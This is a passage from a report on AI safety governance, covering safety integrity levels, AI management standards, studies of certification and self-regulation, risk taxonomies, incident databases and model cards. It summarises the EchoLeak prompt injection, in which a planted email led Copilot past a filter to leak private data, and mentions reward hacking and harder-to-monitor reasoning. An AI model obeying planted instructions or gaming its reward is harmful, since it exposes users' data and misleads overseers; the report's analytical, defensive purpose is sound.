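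0.2 × *p* ≤ 0.0001, so *p* ≤ 0.0005.

The engineers look up this figure in a table of safety integrity levels (SILs), which are bands of permitted failure rates:

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure each time, for systems needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
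| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank needs SIL 3. Engineers use records of how often such parts fail to check whether the equipment is reliable enough. If a hidden fault arises at a rate of λ per hour and staff test the system every *T* hours, the fault goes unnoticed for half of that interval on average, so the probability of failure when needed is roughly λ*T*/2. With one such fault per million hours, yearly tests give 0.0044, which is only SIL 2. Monthly tests give 0.00037, which meets the SIL 3 target. The equipment must also satisfy the standard's rules on backup components and the development process.

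This works for valves because they wear out, and engineers can count the failures of thousands of similar valves. A software bug, by contrast, produces the same error every time the same input arrives. For ordinary software, IEC 61508 therefore mostly prescribes development methods, with stricter ones at higher levels. These methods depend on a specification that reviewers can compare with the code. For a neural network that detects pedestrians, nobody can write a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and no reviewer can trace a requirement to particular numbers inside the network. The 2010 edition advised against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

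The other option is to test the model without examining how it works inside. After *n* independent trials with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. For the tank, showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible. But a car's vision system works continuously, and showing that it meets SIL 3 would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years. A thousand cars driving day and night would need more than three years, and retraining the model would cast doubt on the results from all the earlier hours.

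Even the 3,000 trials are useful evidence only if their inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. Unlike a valve, a model may face people trying to make it fail, and a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs reveals very little about how often they will succeed.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, deals with this problem by requiring the manufacturer to write a safety case, an argument that the product is safe. It doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or specify which sensors to use. UL, an American safety organisation, published the standard in 2020, and Philip Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, led the first draft. The safety case must address a long list of topics, such as how well the training data match the roads and what the vehicle does if a sensor gets dirty. For many topics, the manufacturer may argue that the topic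 doesn't apply, but can't leave it out. An independent assessor then examines the argument.

The manufacturer must also choose measurements that would reveal a wrong assumption once the car is on the road. For example, if the argument assumes that the car almost never loses track of a cyclist, someone has to keep counting how often it does. The main drawback is that UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk. Two conforming vehicles can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a buyer can't compare them as easily as two valves with SIL ratings.

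### The AI standards in use

Besides a risk assessment, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the effects of its AI systems on people. Its annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns. The company must state which controls it applies and justify any it leaves out. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts ISO's general advice on risk management to AI. It contains only guidance, so companies can't get certified under it.

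NIST, the US standards agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It isn't a standard in the strict sense, because a government agency wrote it after public consultation. It groups the work into four functions: "govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers what the system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to deal with first. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions. The framework is voluntary and has no certificate, but it has gained some legal weight. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it found a violation through its own review and substantially follows the supplement or a similar framework.

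A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, since ISO does not issue certificates itself. The body's auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assess whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. In July 2025, ISO published extra requirements for certification bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

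Adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 is hard to measure. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001. Most of the evidence therefore comes from company announcements. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced a certificate for four AI services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later. Anthropic announced one in January 2025. KPMG Canada (2026), which followed in August, said the process had given it experience to share with clients facing the same questions. Consultancies have a commercial reason to get certified early, so their certificates are weak evidence of wider demand.

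### Do certified companies behave better?

Management standards for quality, safety and the environment are old enough that researchers have studied their effects. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that hadn't. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates declined slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. ISO 9001 is about consistent products, so a large effect on injuries would have been surprising.

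OHSAS 18001, a standard written for safety, did better. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied American workplaces certified under it, using certification records from 1995 to 2016 and government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To separate this from the effect of certification, the study matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. It estimates that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%. This method can't rule out that a new manager who cared about safety brought in the standard and other improvements together.

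Environmental certificates have a less encouraging record. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that facilities certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, performed no better overall than uncertified ones, although those that had implemented it thoroughly did perform better. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell how thoroughly a facility has implemented the standard.

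Researchers have studied the voluntary code Responsible Care particularly closely. The American chemical industry created it in 1989, five years after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress. When *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the results, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

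The study used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. In one analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. Another analysis, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, found no significant difference, but this test was weak because few firms had joined or left. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress while doing no better than its competitors.

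*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join Responsible Care. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too, even though nothing had changed in Louisiana. Using differences of this kind among 3,278 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. If companies moved their dirtiest work from plants under pressure to plants elsewhere, the estimate would wrongly count the resulting pollution as an effect of membership.

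Another paper by the same two researchers, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found a very different result for accidents. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A simpler matching method gave only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both estimates show fewer accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies may follow the parts of a code that serve their own interests and neglect the rest.

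Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after Responsible Care was created, an accident at one firm did less harm to other chemical companies. Investors and the public may have given members credit for improvements that the pollution records don't show.

According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that successful programmes need pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks and a way to revise their rules. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. But *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) detected no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. Accidents are rare, so the study could have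 missed a modest improvement.

Outside auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as companies choose and pay the bodies that certify them under ISO standards. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment there. Under the existing system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

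This is stronger evidence than the other studies offer, because plants were assigned to the new system at random. It suggests that a regulator who wants honest AI audits should pay attention to who picks and pays the auditor. But the Gujarat researchers could catch a false report by measuring a chimney's emissions again. An auditor of an AI management system mostly judges documents and interviews, so a lenient opinion is much harder to expose.

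### Comparing standards with company frameworks

AI companies wrote their frontier safety frameworks largely without using the existing standards for managing risk. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 (the general standard for risk management), ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards. The main differences were:

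| Subject | Risk management standards | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to consider | A broad search for foreseeable sources of harm | Mostly a short list fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| When a risk is too high | Criteria based on likelihood and severity | Descriptions of a dangerous capability, rarely with a likelihood |
| How to analyse it | Several methods, described in general terms | Mainly tests of the model, with early signs that trigger deeper tests |
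| Safeguards | General principles, such as putting safe design before warnings | Specific measures, such as misuse filters and release in stages |
| Responsibility | Top management, with separate oversight and enough resources | A named officer or group; most don't specify resources |
| Outsiders | Consultation, but rarely outside testing | Expert advice and, at some companies, outside testing |

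The frameworks also tend not to define risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the medical-device standard ISO 14971 defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. OpenAI's framework refers to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. These definitions can lead to different decisions. If dangerous information is already easy to find, a model that repeats it adds little marginal risk, even though the total risk is high.

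Ziosi and colleagues contrast the frameworks' thresholds with the one in aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has the failure records to support a similar figure for AI-assisted terrorism, but a company could still publish a rough probability and explain how uncertain it is. Readers would then have some way to judge whether the "high" level for cyberattacks represents as much danger as the "high" level for biological weapons, which is unclear from the frameworks.

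Under the standards, a company starts from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model can serve almost any use. This gap is less of a problem when a company uses the model internally, because it knows what its own staff and agents are doing with the model.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards, which supply structure, with the frameworks, which supply measures specific to AI. Several of them work for organisations that develop or promote standards, which may incline them towards that conclusion. They also compared only documents, and companies may do more internally than they publish.

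AI developers could easily borrow some requirements from engineering standards. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that relies on the risk analysis of a similar device must systematically examine how the differences could create new hazards. Anthropic and Meta also compared new models with other models to decide how much testing the new ones needed, but their frameworks didn't make clear whether anyone had to examine the differences in this way.

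## What are risk taxonomies and incident databases good for?

A risk taxonomy gives a company categories but, unlike a standard, no requirements to comply with. People who sort things into the same categories can count them, compare them and find them again. The editors of an incident database collect reports of things that went wrong and label each one by category, so that others can look up similar cases.

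In AI safety, taxonomies have helped mostly with searching and finding gaps in other documents. Incident counts are much less reliable, because they depend on what journalists cover and because people disagree about causes and harms. NASA has run one database that managers seldom used and another that receives thousands of reports a month. The two differed mainly in how NASA treated the people who reported and in who read their reports.

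### What categories make visible

Shared categories make it possible to compare risks and incidents from different sources. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), for example, compares the risks that developers mention in model cards, the risks that researchers list and the incidents that the press has reported. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, and researchers about wider effects on society. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the reported incidents.

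Researchers also use a long list to check a shorter one. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the risks OpenAI chose to test for with 24 categories from an MIT repository. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searches incident reports and research papers for attacks missing from a well-known catalogue.

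Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification in medicine and government, that the people who choose the categories also decide what nobody will count. One of their cases is a list of nursing tasks that a University of Iowa team drew up because hospital records left out much of what nurses did. Once emotional support had a code, a hospital could record and budget for it. But managers could also use the codes to monitor nurses, and any work the list omitted became harder to defend.

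The AI Incident Database ran into a similar problem. Its editors accepted only events in which an AI system had caused harm or nearly done so. Two years after launch, the review queue was full of reports that showed where harm could occur but didn't qualify, so any count of the database's entries left them out. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed a second category, "issues", for these reports.

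### The main AI taxonomies

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, describes five problems using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (negative side effects), or cover its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). The other three problems are supervising a system whose work people can't check often, letting it explore safely, and keeping it reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The list gave researchers problems small enough to work on, and in 2017 a team at DeepMind built simple test environments for several of them. But the paper covers accidents, not deliberate misuse, so it is little help to someone worried about criminals using AI.

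The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader, with 1,725 risks taken from 74 earlier frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). It sorts each risk by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and by one of seven domains, such as misinformation. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), the repository lists equivalent risks from different frameworks as separate entries and doesn't show how to measure any of them. The total therefore counts some risks more than once. A risk with many entries has been written about by many people, but it may not be likely.

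MITRE, which also maintains CVE, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups attackers' techniques by tactic, or goal, such as gaining access or stealing data. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Each technique now has a maturity label, which shows whether it has worked only in research, in a realistic demonstration or in a real attack. These labels are more informative than the asterisks that Alexander's group put on their building patterns, because readers can check the labels against the case studies.

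*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that 16 organisations, mostly banks, security firms and technology companies, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. ATLAS also moved to monthly releases. When MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, it mapped each attack to ATLAS to find the steps that attackers used repeatedly. A defender who blocks one of these steps can stop several attacks at once.

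| Taxonomy | Unit | Who writes it | Evidence behind an entry | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Research problem | Six researchers from companies and universities | Argument and invented examples | None |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risk described in a document | A research team led from MIT | Another framework lists it | Regular updates since August 2024 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's technique | MITRE, with companies | Research, demonstration or real attack | Monthly |
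| OWASP list for language-model applications | Type of weakness | Volunteer security specialists | Mostly practitioners' judgement | 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
| OWASP list for agents | Type of weakness in a system that acts | Volunteer security specialists | Practitioners' judgement and known incidents | First edition in December 2025 |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Type of attack, by the attacker's goal and access | NIST, with university and company researchers | Published research | Editions in 2024 and 2025 |

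The OWASP list for agents includes risks that rarely arise with a simple chatbot, such as poisoned memory and one agent's error spreading to others. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) links its records to these categories and marks any incident that falls outside them. This is sensible, because if editors had to assign every incident to one of the ten categories, they would miss gaps in the list.

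### One flaw under three taxonomies

In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that an outsider could send an employee an email with planted instructions. If Copilot later read that email while answering a question, it could send private data to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything, and the email could get past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.

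An analyst could reasonably classify EchoLeak like this:

| Taxonomy | Most likely label | Other labels that fit |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for language-model applications | Prompt injection | Disclosure of sensitive information; unsafe handling of the model's output |
| MITRE ATLAS | A chain of techniques: indirect prompt injection, evading a defence, taking data out | A longer or shorter chain, depending on how finely the analyst divides the attack |
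| MIT AI Risk Repository | Privacy and security; caused by a human, intentionally, after deployment | Malicious actors; caused by an AI, unintentionally |

The first OWASP option names the weakness and the second names the result. In the MIT repository, the answer depends on whether the analyst considers the attacker, who intended to steal data, or Copilot, which had no such intent. Both answers are correct, but the shares of "intentional" and "unintentional" risks in a chart would depend on which one analysts usually chose.

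They could even disagree about whether EchoLeak was an incident. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI security incident as an event that leads to harm, and records vulnerabilities separately because one vulnerability can cause many incidents or none. By that definition, EchoLeak counts as a vulnerability but not an incident.

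The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people might classify the same event differently. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some of these taxonomies classify incidents by cause and others by harm. This is better than forcing a single answer, but people comparing figures from the database need to check that the figures use the same taxonomy.

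### Do people choose the same category?

Researchers can test a taxonomy by giving several people the same cases and comparing their labels. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

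People agree best on how to classify incidents when there are few categories and they know the system well. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a rulebook to sort failures of a running AI service into four causes, and reached a kappa of 0.89 on a sample of 31. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta agreed on all 20 incidents they labelled, but that sample was tiny and the categories were ambiguous. When a model invented legal advice or citations, the case fitted one category by its cause and another by its consequence, and both people happened to choose the consequence.

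Labelling is harder when people have only public reports to go on. Three of Bieringer's team described five security incidents with free-form tags. Their average agreement on the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags two people share divided by the number that either used, was 0.71, with a range of 0.65 to 0.78. The index doesn't correct for chance, so 0.71 is less impressive than a kappa of 0.71 would be. The largest disagreements were about harm, and two of the three had much less background in that subject. ChatGPT's tags matched the human ones less well, at about 0.55.

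Causes can also be hard to classify. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and tests agreement on the labels for 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the way the system failed. Annotators often have to guess how a system failed, because news stories contain few technical details. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) tells them to draw on similar past incidents and their own expertise. The resulting label can be hard to act on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an incident in which a chatbot insulted minority groups and the recorded cause was "distributional bias".

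Raters agree least when asked how serious a risk is. *Farsight* (2024) had seven raters score 895 harms that people thought AI applications might cause, with three raters for each harm. The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, which is barely better than chance. Raters might agree more about real incidents, which give them more information. Still, any list that ranks risks depends on such judgements, so the order of the OWASP lists deserves less trust than their contents.

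Low agreement between annotators is useful to a taxonomy's editors if they measure it early. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) had annotators label test incidents and used their agreement scores to find definitions that needed rewriting.

### What the AI Incident Database can measure

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, groups reports of the same event under one number. Its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), was written in the hope that developers would search it for failures relevant to their own products. According to Bieringer and colleagues, the database had more than 1,500 entries by July 2026, while a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had more than 16,600. A tenfold gap between two databases with the same broad subject suggests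 that the totals depend more on how each database collects reports than on AI itself.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people use chatbots twice as much as last year, and the share of harms that reach the news rises from 10% to 15%. The number of reported harms triples, even though the chatbots are exactly as dangerous as before.

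The share of incidents that get reported also varies. News-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events covered in English and too few slow or widespread harms. Attention to AI inflates the count, but journalists may also stop covering failures that have become routine, which would lower it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes ways to insure AI agents, suggests that the second effect is much larger. Incident counts are also an unreliable way to compare companies. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have huge numbers of users and get a lot of press coverage, so their high counts don't show that their products are unusually dangerous.

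Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Almost all of those conversations must have come from three composite reports, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The sixfold rise in entries and the several-thousandfold rise in conversations are both correct readings of the database, but neither is a good estimate of how much more dangerous chatbots became.

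One recommended way to estimate how often incidents happen is to treat the total recorded in a database as a minimum, estimate use separately, and give no estimate when the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100. Used this way, the database can prove that a kind of harm has happened and supply realistic cases for tests, but it can't give a rate without outside figures on use. New laws that require some developers to report serious incidents will not fill this gap, because most of those reports will stay confidential.

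### NASA's two databases

NASA put its Lessons Learned system online in 1994 so that engineers on one project could avoid the mistakes of another. After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, Congress's auditors, the GAO, surveyed all of its programme and project managers. GAO's *NASA* (2002) reports that 27% had never heard of the system, and only 23% had submitted a lesson in the previous two years. Most (58%) said NASA's processes for sharing lessons didn't give them the right lessons at the right time.

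Poor categories were part of the problem. The system had more than 900 lessons on subjects from management to technical failures, and managers complained about having to search through irrelevant entries to find a few "jewels". One official said reviewing them took about two weeks. Nobody went back to check whether old lessons were still correct. Managers were also afraid to contribute, because describing a mistake could damage their careers.

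NASA accepted the auditors' recommendations and improved the search function, but this didn't fix the system. Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) found that only 16 of 28 project managers had used it and 12 had contributed. NASA had meanwhile weakened its policy, which no longer explicitly required managers to use the system. More funding didn't necessarily bring more contributions. Over three years, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000, some of it for agency-wide work, and contributed five.

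NASA also runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began after a crash near Washington in December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

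The aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for the system, but NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report themselves to the body that can punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA also won't fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Staff remove names and destroy the original reports, and NASA says the system has never exposed anyone who reported.

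Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They may telephone the reporter for details. They code the most useful reports themselves, so reporters don't have to choose the right category. If they see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it. One alert led Los Angeles airport to enlarge a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather. By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

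Project managers had to write up their own failures, under their own names, for a database that their colleagues had to search themselves. Pilots are protected when they report, and paid experts read their reports. These differences probably explain much of the result, but aviation reports are also easier to reuse. Thousands of crews fly the same routes in the same aircraft, so one pilot's warning is immediately useful to others, whereas each spacecraft is nearly unique.

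A large number of reports also doesn't prove that a system prevents accidents, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many its own system has prevented. Aviation data are selective too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites interviews in which pilots in Greece described holding back reports for fear of blame, and a finding that voluntary reporting increases after accidents. Analysts can use such reports to find hazards, but not to calculate how common they are.

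AI incident databases have better search tools than NASA's old system, but they still depend mostly on reports from outsiders. An engineer who notices a near miss inside an AI company has little reason to report it to a public database and may have good reasons not to. To copy aviation's reporting system, a government would have to offer that engineer protection, choose a body other than the regulator to receive the report, and pay people to read it.

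### A taxonomy of safety judgements

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Maria Federica Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of decisions instead of risks. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, would publish a list of the points where developers have to make a judgement that science alone can't settle. Developers would have to say what they decided at each point and on what principle, but the Office wouldn't tell them what to decide.

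One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This makes OpenAI more likely to overestimate a dangerous ability than to miss one. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but objects that the company's report presents it like any other technical detail. Her other examples are OpenAI's decision to release Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to a model, Mythos 5.1, before release. She argues that a common list would let regulators compare companies and ask why one keeps making unusual choices.

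The most serious objection is that companies would classify their own decisions, which are the kind of thing people classify least consistently. If trained coders disagree about what harm an incident did, two companies could easily file the same choice under different headings, or one could call it a technical matter and leave it out. The Office would then be comparing how companies fill in the form rather than what they decided. A company could also cite its completed form as proof of openness even though its most important decision was missing because it fit no category.

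Martino Lena could answer that a disputed label is still better than a hidden choice, since critics can at least argue with the label. Before requiring anything, the AI Office could run an inexpensive test by drafting the list, giving several people the same published safety reports, and checking whether they find the same decisions and put them under the same headings.

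## What do model cards and system cards tell their readers?

Developers write model cards and system cards about their own models, whereas incident databases depend mostly on reports from outsiders. A developer knows its model better than anyone else does, but also wants people to use it.

Developers use cards mainly to explain how they built a model and write much less about where it fails. The cards for leading models have grown from a page or two to hundreds of pages, but companies published the cards for some of those models late or not at all. A few specialists have used detailed cards to find gaps in a company's evidence. There is very little evidence that cards change what ordinary users do.

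### Datasheets and warning labels

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took its idea from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers can choose a capacitor from this information alone. People who trained AI models had nothing similar for their data, although flawed data, like a faulty capacitor, can cause problems throughout a system.

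Gebru and colleagues' datasheet has seven groups of questions, on a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators state, for example, who paid for the data and whether the people in it consented. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read the questions before collecting anything, while they could still change their plans. For the same reason, they worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed filling in datasheets automatically. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

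One weakness of the electronics analogy is that AI developers borrowed the datasheet without having shared tests. Capacitor makers write their datasheets to international standards that specify how to test a component, so a buyer can compare two capacitors.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page document to accompany each trained model. The document has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The intended-use section also lists uses to avoid, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. Other researchers compare the card to a nutrition label.

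Their main demand was that developers report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a serious failure. Three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men, but had error rates of up to 33% for darker-skinned women. This is part of the example card for a program that detects smiles, in shortened form:

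| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles to photos, describing pictures to blind people, finding photos of people smiling |
| Uses to avoid | Detecting emotions |
| Factors tested | Gender and age group, as other people judged them from the photo |
| Metrics | Four error rates, each with a 95% confidence interval |
| Evaluation data | Photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces |
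| Caveats | No results by race or skin type; gender recorded only as male or female |

When the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men than among women. These errors would probably be acceptable to someone building a photo album, but they would be unacceptable in screening job applicants. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the person who writes it, and recommended using cards alongside outside audits.

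### What developers fill in

The format spread quickly on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models there in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search showed which sections the developers had filled in:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
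|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The training section is easy to write because the developer already has the settings. Writing about limitations takes extra work and may discourage people from using the model. The share of cards with a limitations or evaluation section fell over time. When developers did report test results, they mostly gave one figure for the whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had hoped to end.

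The environmental sections are a small example of how defaults affect documentation. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 used text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically. Without those tools, only 97 of the 32,111 cards would have covered the subject. Automation fills in the section, but it removes the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from the writer.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later and much smaller study, examined 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its computing needs and some measure of performance. About 60% mentioned uses to avoid, and only about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's decisions. These figures are higher than Liang's, but the samples and categories differ too much for the comparison to show that cards improved.

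Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card affects how many people use a model. A Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards were added in two batches, and the team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the first batch of 26 models, compared with 2.4% for the models without new cards. For the second batch of 16, they rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%).

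Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and affected the comparison models too. Downloads are also a poor measure of safety, because a good card should sometimes persuade a reader not to use a model.

### From model cards to system cards

A developer can list what a smile detector is for, but not everything a general chatbot might be used for. A chatbot's safety also depends partly on filters and other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI was already using the name "system card" in 2022, for its image generator DALL·E 2. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes how the card went from a modest technical document to the place where a company explains a release to regulators, journalists and the public at once.

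One of the first model cards, by Mitchell and colleagues, covers Perspective API, a program from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is very different. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one model with two levels of safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the card section by section.

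| | Perspective API, 2018 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
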